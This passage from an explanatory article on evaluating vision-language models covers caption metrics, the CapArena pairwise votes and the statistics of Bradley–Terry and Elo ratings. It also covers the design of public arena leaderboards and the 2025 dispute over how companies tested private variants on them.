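In a dataset of 1,000 images, a word that appears in the references of 500 images gets a factor of log 2, or 0.7. A word that appears in the references of only 5 images gets log 200, or 5.3. Each sentence becomes a vector, or list, of such weights. CIDEr is the average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the caption's vector and those of the references, averaged again over *n*-grams of one to four words. A caption therefore scores well if it mentions the unusual things that most people mentioned. Vedantam and colleagues knew that this measures how typical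 a caption is, and that people don't always like the most typical caption best.

### Matching objects and relations

SPICE ignores word order and compares content. A parser turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. The reference above gives five items: cyclists, the cyclists are two, a bus, the bus is red, and the cyclists ride past the bus. The score combines precision and recall:

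SPICE = 2 × matching items / (items in the caption + items in the reference)

The caption with the car also has five items, of which two match, so it scores 4/10. The paraphrase has seven items: people, their number (two), bikes, the people being on the bikes, a bus, its colour, and the people passing the bus. The bus and its colour match because SPICE also accepts synonyms, so the score is 4/12.

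| Caption | Shared words | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cyclists ride past a red car | 6 of 7 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Two people on bikes pass a scarlet bus | 3 of 8 | 0 | 0.33 |

SPICE gives the two captions nearly equal scores but still scores the wrong one higher. A second reference that mentioned people on bikes would help, which is why COCO has at least five references per image.

Anderson and colleagues tested the metrics on the 15 entries in COCO's 2015 captioning contest, plus human captions. They correlated each metric with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. BLEU-4 also correlated at −0.63 with people's ratings of detail, so systems that wrote more detailed captions tended to get lower BLEU-4 scores.

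### Comparing the caption with the image

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did away with references. Their metric uses CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image–caption pairs to turn images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and its caption. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity of image and caption, 0)

The factor of 2.5 is there because the similarities rarely exceed 0.4, and it stretches them to a range of about 0 to 1.

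On short captions, CLIPScore matched human ratings better than the older metrics did. Hessel and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the metric's ordering with people's ordering for each pair of captions that people rated differently. It ranges from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair is in the same order. On a set of captions that people had rated from 1 to 4, CLIPScore scored 0.512, SPICE 0.449 and BLEU-4 0.308.

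A test on pairs of human captions shows that this success came from detecting captions that didn't match the photo. When one of the two captions belonged to a different photo, CLIPScore picked the right one 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it picked the one most annotators preferred only 56.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The annotators had compared the captions with a reference and never saw the photo, so some of their preferences may have had little to do with the image.

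### Spotting bad captions and ranking good ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found that the same problem affects most published results. They examined three recent datasets in which people rated captions on five levels. About a quarter of the ratings are at the lowest level, mostly for captions that don't fit the image at all. Kendall's τ then splits exactly into two parts:

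τ = *a* × (2 × AUC − 1) + *b* × τ(rest)

AUC is the probability that the metric gives a caption with the lowest rating a lower score than a caption with a better rating. τ(rest) is Kendall's τ on the captions above the lowest rating. The weights *a* and *b* depend only on the dataset. On Polaris, one of the three, they are 0.45 and 0.55. The best metric there had an AUC of 0.967 and a τ(rest) of about 0.33, so its total was about 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60. About 70% of that total came from separating the lowest-rated captions from the rest, which nearly all recent metrics do equally well.

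On all three datasets, CLIPScore beats BLEU-1, which only counts single-word matches, when those captions are included but loses to it when they are removed. The second result is the relevant one for comparing current VLMs, because these models rarely write a caption for the wrong photo.

The best metrics on these datasets were VLM judges that marked each caption from 0 to 9, using the image and the references. Zhang and colleagues used the probability-weighted mark described in the previous section. The judges were not trained on human ratings, but some rival metrics were, which caused another problem because the datasets share material. One dataset's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test ratings. After training on that set, a metric called Pearl scored 0.613 on Polaris, which would have ranked it first. When retrained without the shared items, it scored 0.576 and ranked twelfth.

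These correlations mostly compare captions of different photos. Zhang and colleagues also examined which of two captions of the same photo people prefer, but they had only 539 usable pairs in Polaris and 308 in a second dataset, too few to tell any of the top eight metrics apart. CapArena, Cheng and colleagues' study of detailed captions, has more than 6,000 pairs.

### How CapArena collected its votes

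Cheng and colleagues began with pointwise evaluation, in which annotators rated one caption at a time from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the photo, so annotators found it hard to choose a precise rating, and their ratings were inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues don't report how inconsistent the ratings were. They switched to showing two captions and asking which was better, with ties allowed. Vedantam and colleagues had made a similar choice in 2014, arguing that it is easier to say which of two sentences is closer to a third than to rate the similarity from 1 to 5.

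The photos came from DOCCI, a dataset of everyday scenes with long, careful human descriptions. These descriptions competed anonymously with captions from 14 VLMs, five of them commercial and nine open. The guidelines had three main criteria:

- **Precision:** the caption matches the details of the image, including colours, numbers, positions and postures.
- **Informativeness:** the caption covers the important content. "An otter" is better than "a small animal".
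- **Hallucination:** a caption that describes things clearly absent from the image gets a heavy penalty.

Annotators also had to ignore style and prefer the shorter of two equally informative captions. One suggestion was to imagine describing the photo to a visually impaired person.

Some votes were easy to justify. In one photo, a car had a large scrape along its side. GPT-4o mini mentioned the scrape and won against InternVL2, which wrote that the car had no apparent damage. In another, Llama 3.2 described the figure in a mural as a woman, and GPT-4o called it possibly a deity. Neither was wrong, but GPT-4o won for being more informative.

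The guidelines set no exact weights, so they don't settle a case like the street photo from the first section, where the rich caption is far more informative but invents a yellow helmet. One annotator might treat the helmet as a wrong detail, and another as an invented object that deserves the heavy penalty.

The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They practised on 100 captions, discussed the guidelines together, and cast 6,522 votes between October 2024 and February 2025. Two annotators judged each of 400 randomly chosen pairs and agreed 78.2% of the time. Agreement was 68.3% in a table that counts ties as verdicts and covers 100 pairs at each of four difficulty levels. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but ties probably account for much of it. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for automatic judges,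 whose ties also count. Cheng and colleagues report that people mostly disagreed about which parts of an image matter, and that few disagreements were plain mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength rating for each competitor from wins and losses. GPT-4o's descriptions matched or beat the human ones. Most open models were well behind, but InternVL2-26B was the main exception. The human descriptions sometimes left out details that a longer look would have caught, such as a poster in a window behind a yacht, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o sees better than people do.

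### Metrics against votes

Cheng and colleagues used the votes to test the metrics on long captions. For each pair of captions, they converted a metric's two scores into a verdict, as the first section described, and checked whether it matched the human verdict. They then recalculated the ranking of models from the metric's verdicts and compared it with the human ranking by Spearman correlation. They also tested GPT-4o as a pairwise judge and caption length as a metric, with the longer caption always winning.

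| Judge | Agreement with votes | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | −0.226 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| Caption length | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.943 |

CLIPScore does no better than picking one of the three verdicts at random. Its correlation is negative, so it tends to rank better models lower. It does worst on the easiest pairs, those between a strong and a weak model, where its verdicts match people's only 26.6% of the time.

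One cause is that CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a caption. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large dataset of captioned images, rejects CLIP's scores for long captions for this reason and recommends encoders that accept more text, such as LongCLIP. But LongCLIPScore, which uses LongCLIP, also has a negative correlation in CapArena, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation. Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in *MSD-Score*. CLIP represents the whole caption as one vector, so mentioning a cat that isn't in the image hardly changes the score if everything else is right.

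Caption length predicts votes on single pairs slightly better than METEOR does, although annotators were told not to reward length for its own sake. Longer captions usually contain more information, which annotators were told to reward, so the votes alone can't separate a preference for information from a preference for length. METEOR's emphasis on recall may help it for the same reason.

GPT-4o's lead in the table could come from the format or from the judge's ability. GPT-4o compared captions side by side, while the other metrics scored them separately, but it is also a far more capable judge than a program that counts words. In Zhang and colleagues' study, VLM judges that gave scores also had strong results, which suggests that the judge's ability explains at least part of the lead.

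### How a metric can be right about captions and wrong about models

GPT-4o's agreement with people on individual pairs is only 4.3 percentage points higher than caption length's, yet its ranking of models is much closer to theirs. The accuracy of a judge's ranking depends on whether its errors are random or favour particular models, as in the first section's example with models X and Y.

Suppose a model wins a share *w* of its comparisons according to people, and ignore ties. If a judge reverses each verdict at random with probability *e*, the model's measured win rate is

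*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*w*

With *e* = 0.3, a model with a true win rate of 60% scores 54%, and a model with a true win rate of 50% still scores 50%. The gap shrinks, but with enough comparisons the order stays the same as long as *e* is below 0.5. If the judge also favors the second model's style, and this adds 5 percentage points to its win rate, the second model scores 55% and moves ahead. More comparisons won't fix this, because the extra 5 points don't average out.

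Cheng and colleagues looked for such errors by subtracting each model's win rate in the human votes from its win rate under each metric. On average, METEOR was off by almost twice as much as the GPT-4o judge, and caption length was especially biased as a metric. Length is a misleading measure of quality. On their automatic benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than GPT-4o even though its captions were 3.6 times as long.

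Kan and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with small VLMs as pairwise judges and with their own metric, Soft-MSD. The two measures came apart even more:

| Judge | Agreement with votes | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-MSD | 57.6% | 0.398 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 58.8% | 0.698 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 53.5% | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.2% | 0.903 |

Of these judges, Qwen2.5-VL is the worst on single pairs but the best at ranking models. Soft-MSD matches METEOR on single pairs but is much worse at ranking models. The ranking includes so few models that a small difference between two correlations means little, but the gap between 0.398 and 0.903 is large.

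The design of Soft-MSD may explain part of its poor ranking. It compares parts of the image with parts of the caption and subtracts a penalty from the overall similarity. The penalty covers both omissions (parts of the image with no matching words) and unsupported words, but the balance depends on the caption's length *L*. Omissions get the weight

1 / (1 + e^((*L* − 20)/3))

At a length of 40, this is only about 0.1%. Most detailed captions are longer, so the penalty hardly reflects omissions, although CapArena's annotators cared about them.

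### Close pairs

Cheng and colleagues sorted the pairs into four levels by how far apart the two models were in the ranking. Level 1 includes GPT-4o against LLaVA-1.5, one of the weakest models, and level 4 includes GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and caption length both do worse as the models get closer, and so do people:

| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
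| A second person | 81.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 64.7% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| Caption length | 67.2% | 59.3% | 55.2% | 52.1% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that VLM judges still struggle with fine distinctions. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o trails the human figures by 8 points at level 3 and 6 at level 4, and each human figure comes from 100 pairs and has a standard error of about 5 points.

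A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If opinions on a pair are split, a judge that always gives the majority view will match a randomly chosen person more often than a second person will. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, on two datasets, the three VLM judges that saw references matched individual ratings better than the average of other people's ratings did.

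Errors on close pairs do limited harm to a ranking of models if they are random, because they mostly swap adjacent models. They matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last.

### The automatic version

Collecting thousands of votes for every new model isn't practical, so Cheng and colleagues built CapArena-Auto. It has 600 photos from DOCCI, chosen to cover 149 groups of similar images. The new model captions each photo, and GPT-4o compares the caption with one from a baseline model, using the human description as a reference. The benchmark uses a strong baseline (GPT-4o), a middling one (CogVLM) and a weak one (MiniCPM), because a single baseline could be so strong or so weak that most new models would get nearly the same score. Each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one.

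The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking, compared with 0.859 for a ranking by METEOR scores on DOCCI and 0.341 for one by BLEU-4 scores. The 0.943 may be slightly optimistic for new models, because Cheng and colleagues chose the judge that had best matched the CapArena votes and then tested the benchmark on models from the same study.

### Other images and newer models

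CapArena covers everyday photos, captions from 2024 models, and the judgments of a small group of students who had agreed on guidelines. Other people might weigh detail against accuracy differently, and an expert might judge a medical scan by criteria that the guidelines don't mention.

Kan and colleagues also used DocENT, a set of expert judgments on descriptions of artworks and other complex scenes. CLIPScore identified the better description in 53.5% of the pairs and Soft-MSD in 64.8%, so CLIPScore's weakness extends beyond everyday photos. *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (2026) adds human rankings of captions for aerial images, with three captions per image drawn from a pool of six models.

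*MONET* reports another large pairwise study, with 5,000 images. Annotators could choose either caption, "Both are good" or "Neither", which meant that neither caption was accurate. The last two options separate two kinds of tie that CapArena records as one. But the ratings count "Both are good" as a draw and leave out "Neither" votes, so they don't show how often both captions failed.

*VCap* (2026) compares newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 images. A judge model compares the captions for each image and lists facts that each caption leaves out or gets wrong, and people then confirm or reject each item. This records why a caption lost, which a vote for the better caption does not. The list of omissions comes from the other captions, so if all five models leave out the same detail, none of them loses a point for it. The study's own captioning model came first, so a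 test by an outside group would be useful.

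## Turning side-by-side votes into a ranking

Unlike CapArena, a public arena collects votes from anyone who visits its website, and visitors supply their own images and questions. Both need a method for turning thousands of pairwise votes into a ranking of models.

### From upload to rating

Suppose a user opens Arena, the website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. She uploads the street photo and asks whether the street would suit a child who is learning to ride. As Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) explain in *VisionArena*, the site picks two VLMs if the first message contains an image, and two text-only models if it doesn't. The answers appear side by side without the models' names. She can continue the conversation with both models before she votes for one or declares a tie, and the site then shows the names.

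Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that exclude votes. One drops conversations where the user tried to identify the models, which make up less than 4% of votes. Another limits how often the same popular prompt can count, and removes about 10%. Arena also ignores users whose votes look arbitrary, and on the vision leaderboard it discards requests to generate an image.

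A program then recalculates every model's rating from all the remaining votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which CapArena also used. Each model *i* gets a single number, *R*ᵢ. Arenas usually put these numbers on the scale of Elo, the rating system used in chess. On that scale, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

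Only the difference between the two ratings matters. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To get from a win rate *p* to a gap in points, one reverses the formula:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If A wins 70 of 100 votes against B, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(70/30), or about 147 points.

| Win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 241 |
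| 90% | 382 |

With many models, usually no set of ratings reproduces every win rate exactly. The program therefore looks for the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, it maximises the log-likelihood

Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × log P(*i* beats *j*)

where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. For A and B alone this is 70 × log *p* + 30 × log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.7.

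The rating model also predicts results for pairs that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The two rating gaps add up to 294 points, so A should beat C about 84.5% of the time. An arena can therefore rank a hundred models without collecting votes on every pair.

But the prediction can be wrong. Suppose users then compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 60. With 100 votes on each of the three pairs, the best fit puts A 72 points above B and B 72 points above C:

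| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 60.3% |
| B against C | 70% | 60.3% |
| A against C | 60% | 69.7% |

The order is still A, B, C, but all three fitted win rates are about 10 percentage points off. If the true rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C, more votes won't correct the error, because a single score per model can't represent C doing unusually well against A.

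### Ties, intervals and the order of votes

The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so arenas commonly count a tie as half a win for each model. Lu and colleagues did this for their WildVision arena by entering every vote twice, so that a win counted as two wins and a tie as one win for each model.

When a tie counts as half a win, very different records can produce the same rating. If A wins 10 votes against B and ties the other 90, its score is 55 out of 100 and its lead is 35 points. It would have the same lead after 55 wins and 45 losses.

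Every rating also has a margin of error, which arenas have often estimated by bootstrapping. To bootstrap A's 70 wins in 100 votes, a program draws 100 votes at random from the originals, putting each one back before drawing the next. One such sample might contain 74 wins, for a gap of 182 points, and another 66 wins, for a gap of 115. After many samples, the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval, here roughly 80 to 230 points. Chou and colleagues refitted their ratings 100 times in this way. In July 2025 Arena switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

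Chatbot Arena originally used Elo's own method, which updates two ratings after each vote instead of fitting all the votes together:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability from the formula above, so an upset moves the ratings more than a predictable win. *K* sets the size of each rating change. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on such settings.

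Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings and *K* is 32. If A wins the first ten votes and B wins the next ten, A ends 130 points behind. Reversing the order puts A 130 points ahead. Bradley–Terry rates the two models equally in either order.

Giving more weight to recent results makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline. A released model usually stays the same, so its older votes are as informative as its newer ones. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that, if a fixed true value exists, scores fitted to all the votes settle on it, while scores updated vote by vote never do.

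### WildVision and the votes against both answers

WildVision was one of the first arenas for VLMs. Lu and colleagues report 8,076 votes in 102 days:

| Vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left answer is better | 2,932 | 36.3% |
| Right answer is better | 2,839 | 35.2% |
| Tie | 979 | 12.1% |
| Both answers are bad | 1,326 | 16.4% |

In May 2024, GPT-4o led the ranking of 22 models with 1235 points, followed by GPT-4V with 1132. The 103-point gap implies that GPT-4o would win 64% of its votes against GPT-4V, but it won 77%. GPT-4o had only 434 votes against all opponents combined, so chance may explain much of the difference. The prediction was closer for Reka Flash, in third place, which should have won 46% of its votes against GPT-4V and won 42%.

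In about one vote in six, the user judged both answers to be bad. A rating based on wins can't show this. Counting these votes as ties treats two bad answers the same as two equally good ones. If the arena drops them, every model could start failing twice as often without changing the ratings, as long as users who had a preference still chose the same models at the same rates.

An arena could publish the share of each model's votes that are "both bad". That share would also depend on the model's opponents and on how hard the questions were, but it would at least show whether the top model usually gives an acceptable answer.

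### Comparing every model with one baseline

A new model needs many votes before an arena can rate it. Lu and colleagues therefore built an automatic benchmark, WildVision-Bench, from 500 varied images and questions that users had submitted. For each item, GPT-4o compares the new model's answer with an answer from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is always the baseline. It picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Here are the results for three of the models:

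| Verdict against the baseline | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | LLaVA-NeXT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 255 | 54 | 62 |
| Better | 148 | 99 | 107 |
| Tie | 14 | 47 | 25 |
| Worse | 72 | 228 | 167 |
| Much worse | 11 | 72 | 139 |
| **Win rate** | 80.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| **Reward** | 56.4 | −16.5 | −21.4 |

The reward is an average in which "much better" counts as 100, "better" as 50, a tie as 0, "worse" as −50, and "much worse" as −100. LLaVA-NeXT beat the baseline more often than Claude 3 Haiku did, but Haiku has the higher reward because it tied more often and was rated "much worse" less often.

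With a fixed baseline, a model's score doesn't change when other models join the benchmark. But the baseline eventually becomes too weak. If one model beats it on 98% of 500 items and another on 99%, only five items separate them. This would be a gap of 122 points on the Elo scale, yet a few odd verdicts could reverse it. CapArena-Auto uses three baselines of different strengths, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

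Performance against one opponent may also be a poor guide to performance against others. In the example with A, B and C, a benchmark with B as the baseline would score A at 70% and C at 30%. Those scores suggest a much larger gap than A's 60% against C directly.

The benchmark's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the arena's. This is a good result, but the arena's ratings ranged from 827 to 1235, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The benchmark's questions also came from the arena. The judge agreed with users much less closely on single votes. In a separate test, GPT-4V agreed with users on 57% of votes when it could choose among all four options, and on 78% when only left and right counted. It often missed cases where users had called both answers bad.

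The correlation may also not carry over to another arena. Chou and colleagues built a similar benchmark from 500 Chatbot Arena prompts and found that it predicted that site's vision ranking far better than WildVision-Bench did. WildVision's users most often uploaded images related to entertainment, such as films and games, while Chatbot Arena's users often submitted homework problems, diagrams and images containing text.

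### What changes a rating besides the model

Adding 100 points to every rating leaves all the predicted win rates the same, so the level of the scale is arbitrary. For example, in late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1527 points but only fourth on its web development leaderboard with 1769, according to IT之家's weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

A model's rating can also stay almost the same while its rank falls. On LMArena's *Vision Arena* leaderboard for 6 October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1241 points. By 13 March 2026, it had 1248 points but was ninth.

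Adding a model to the ranking can change the gap between two existing models if the new model's results don't fit the formula. A led B by 147 points when they were the only two models. After the votes on C were added, the lead fell to 72 points, although none of the votes between A and B had changed.

The overall ranking can depend on which images users upload. In WildVision, Reka Flash was slightly ahead of Claude 3 Opus overall, with 1107 points to 1100. Claude 3 Opus led on entertainment images, 1111 to 1069, while Reka Flash led on images that call for expert knowledge, 1191 to 1128. These ratings rest on few votes.

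The mix of prompts in an arena may also differ from everyday use. Chou and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena's anonymous comparisons, called battles, with conversations in which users had chosen one model by name. Users asked for captions, jokes and creative writing more often in battles, and for help with coding, homework and diagrams more often when they had chosen the model. They suspect that the users who chose a model wanted free help with their daily tasks. If so, the votes under-represent the work that people most want done.

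**Cycles.** Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 votes out of 100. Every model has won 100 of its 200 votes, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. Someone choosing between A and B should pick A, but can't tell that from the ranking.

Users' questions change over time, and a retired model's votes come only from the older ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in Russian on Chatbot Arena's text side rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second, and the tasks gradually shifted towards the second. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when D stayed.

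Retirements can also break the links between models. If no votes connect the old models with the new ones, or if the new ones have won every comparison, no single finite gap between the two groups' ratings fits the votes best, so those ratings can't be compared across groups.

### The criticism of 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about how Chatbot Arena treated the companies whose models it ranked. Singh and colleagues used data on 2 million votes, mostly on text-only answers. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. LMArena, the company that ran the site at the time, published a reply.

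The most serious charge from Singh and colleagues is that companies could privately test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see the scores, and release only the best one. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

Choosing the highest score biases the result upward even when the variants are identical. Suppose a company enters 50 copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 11 points above the model's true rating. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives the same figure for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

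Singh and colleagues' own simulation suggested much larger gains, reported as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena has the better argument when it objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose this amount arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site by entering the same VLM, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extended about 20 points in either direction, and a 17-point gap means an expected win rate of only 52%. But a company that can hide the lower score and publish the higher one still benefits from the noise, at least until enough new votes arrive.

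Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Here the higher score may reflect a better model, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best version is a good thing. Everyone benefits if users prefer that version because it is more accurate, but the gain may not extend to other uses if the model has only learned to match arena voters' tastes.

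Meta's Llama 4 shows that this concern is realistic. Meta entered an experimental version in the arena, customised to win people's votes. The arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). They added the public version to the arena and changed their rules. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address companies' ability to hide low scores.

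Access to data was another complaint. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. More battles give a company more users' prompts to learn from. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. The two sides also disputed the share of open models, mostly because they defined the term differently. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with only their weights published. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9% for all open models.

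To test whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small text-only model with different shares of arena data. GPT-4o then judged the copies' answers against Llama 3.1 8B's on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 arena prompts.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

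The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Training on arena prompts can therefore improve answers to similar prompts without improving results on an exam, which could be a real but narrow benefit for users with such requests. LMArena points out that no human votes were involved, so a model might not gain as much in the arena itself.

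Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models named only 47. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that a public list has recorded them since 15 June 2025.

Since September 2025, the site has also labelled scores from anonymous pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the bias from picking the highest score. But the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several variants and receive the scores privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the rules include neither requirement.

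### Vision Arena in late 2026

LMArena now calls itself Arena, and its Vision Arena is the largest public leaderboard for VLMs. It started in June 2024, when LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reported 17,429 votes in two weeks. By 13 March 2026 it had 694,202 votes on 102 models, according to Arena (2026). The top four, with names from a copy of the leaderboard by CodeSOTA (2026), were:

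| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1288 ± 8 | 13,037 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1279 ± 10 | 6,186 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 Chat | 1278 ± 13 | 2,922 | 1 to 6 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1274 ± 8 | 12,634 | 1 to 6 |

A model's rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank it could have, given the confidence intervals. Gemini 3 Pro's interval starts at 1280. Three other models have intervals that reach above 1280, so its worst possible rank is fourth. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

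This rule is cautious, because two scores are unlikely to both be off by their full margins of error in the directions that would close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 14 points, and their intervals of ±8 points overlap by 2 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points, so the lead is probably real. It is also small, since 14 points correspond to a win rate of 52%. The gap between the top and bottom of the leaderboard was 405 points, or a win rate of 91%.

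The top of the leaderboard has probably changed since March. According to its changelog, Arena added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in October. By 26 October it had listed Gemini 4 Argon for text, coding and agents but not for vision.

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to votes on models that appear often. This matters when the formula doesn't fit perfectly. If models A and B had met 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, an unweighted fit would mostly follow the votes on A and B. The weighting widens the confidence intervals, especially on the vision leaderboard, where each model has fewer votes.

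Arena had been turning 10% of users' conversations with a single model into battles between two random models, and in May 2026 it began to count the votes from these battles. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Arena corrects for each bias by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the left-hand side, the formula becomes

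P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_right − *R*_left − *c*)/400))

and the program estimates *c* together with the ratings. If the left answer won 53% of the votes between equally good models, *c* would be about 21 points, and the ratings would no longer include this advantage. Chou and colleagues use the same method to correct for the style of an answer.

The prompts behind the new votes are also longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena expected scores to shift slightly as it added the votes from March to May, so part of any change in a model's score over that period may come from the new mix of questions.

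## How far people agree, and what their votes reward

Two people who vote on the same pair of answers often choose differently. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. A voter who only glances at the street photo may reward the rich caption for its yellow helmet without noticing that the cyclist is bareheaded. Sometimes the question is unclear. "Describe this photo" could mean a label for an album, which suits the short caption, or a full account for a blind reader, which suits the rich one. And sometimes both voters have looked carefully and understood the question the same way, but disagree about whether the invented helmet is worse than the missing bakery.

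More careful voters would remove the mistakes and a clearer prompt would remove the misunderstandings, but people would still want different things from a caption.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of text-only answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read samples of pairs on which annotators had preferred different answers and assigned one or more causes to each:

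| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The table leaves out disputes about refusals. Not all disputes about errors come from annotator mistakes, since two people can notice the same error and disagree about how serious it is. The shares are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

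When judging images, annotators can also disagree about what is visible. For *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators gave yes-or-no judgments on the same 50 examples in each language. They mostly agreed but sometimes differed over whether an object was white or gray, or whether to accept a plausible detail that the image didn't confirm.

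People can also agree about the qualities of two answers and still pick different winners. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of text answers, seven people rated 21 disputed pairs. They agreed on the better answer only 57.6% of the time but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time, so they must often have weighed the same observations differently. Some attributes were more disputed than others, though. When judges in the study chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness but only 66.0% of the time about whether the final answer was correct.

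Careless reading may contribute less to disagreement between annotators than one would expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how much of each text answer annotators read, and found no link between reading less and disagreeing more.

### How three consistent voters produce a cycle

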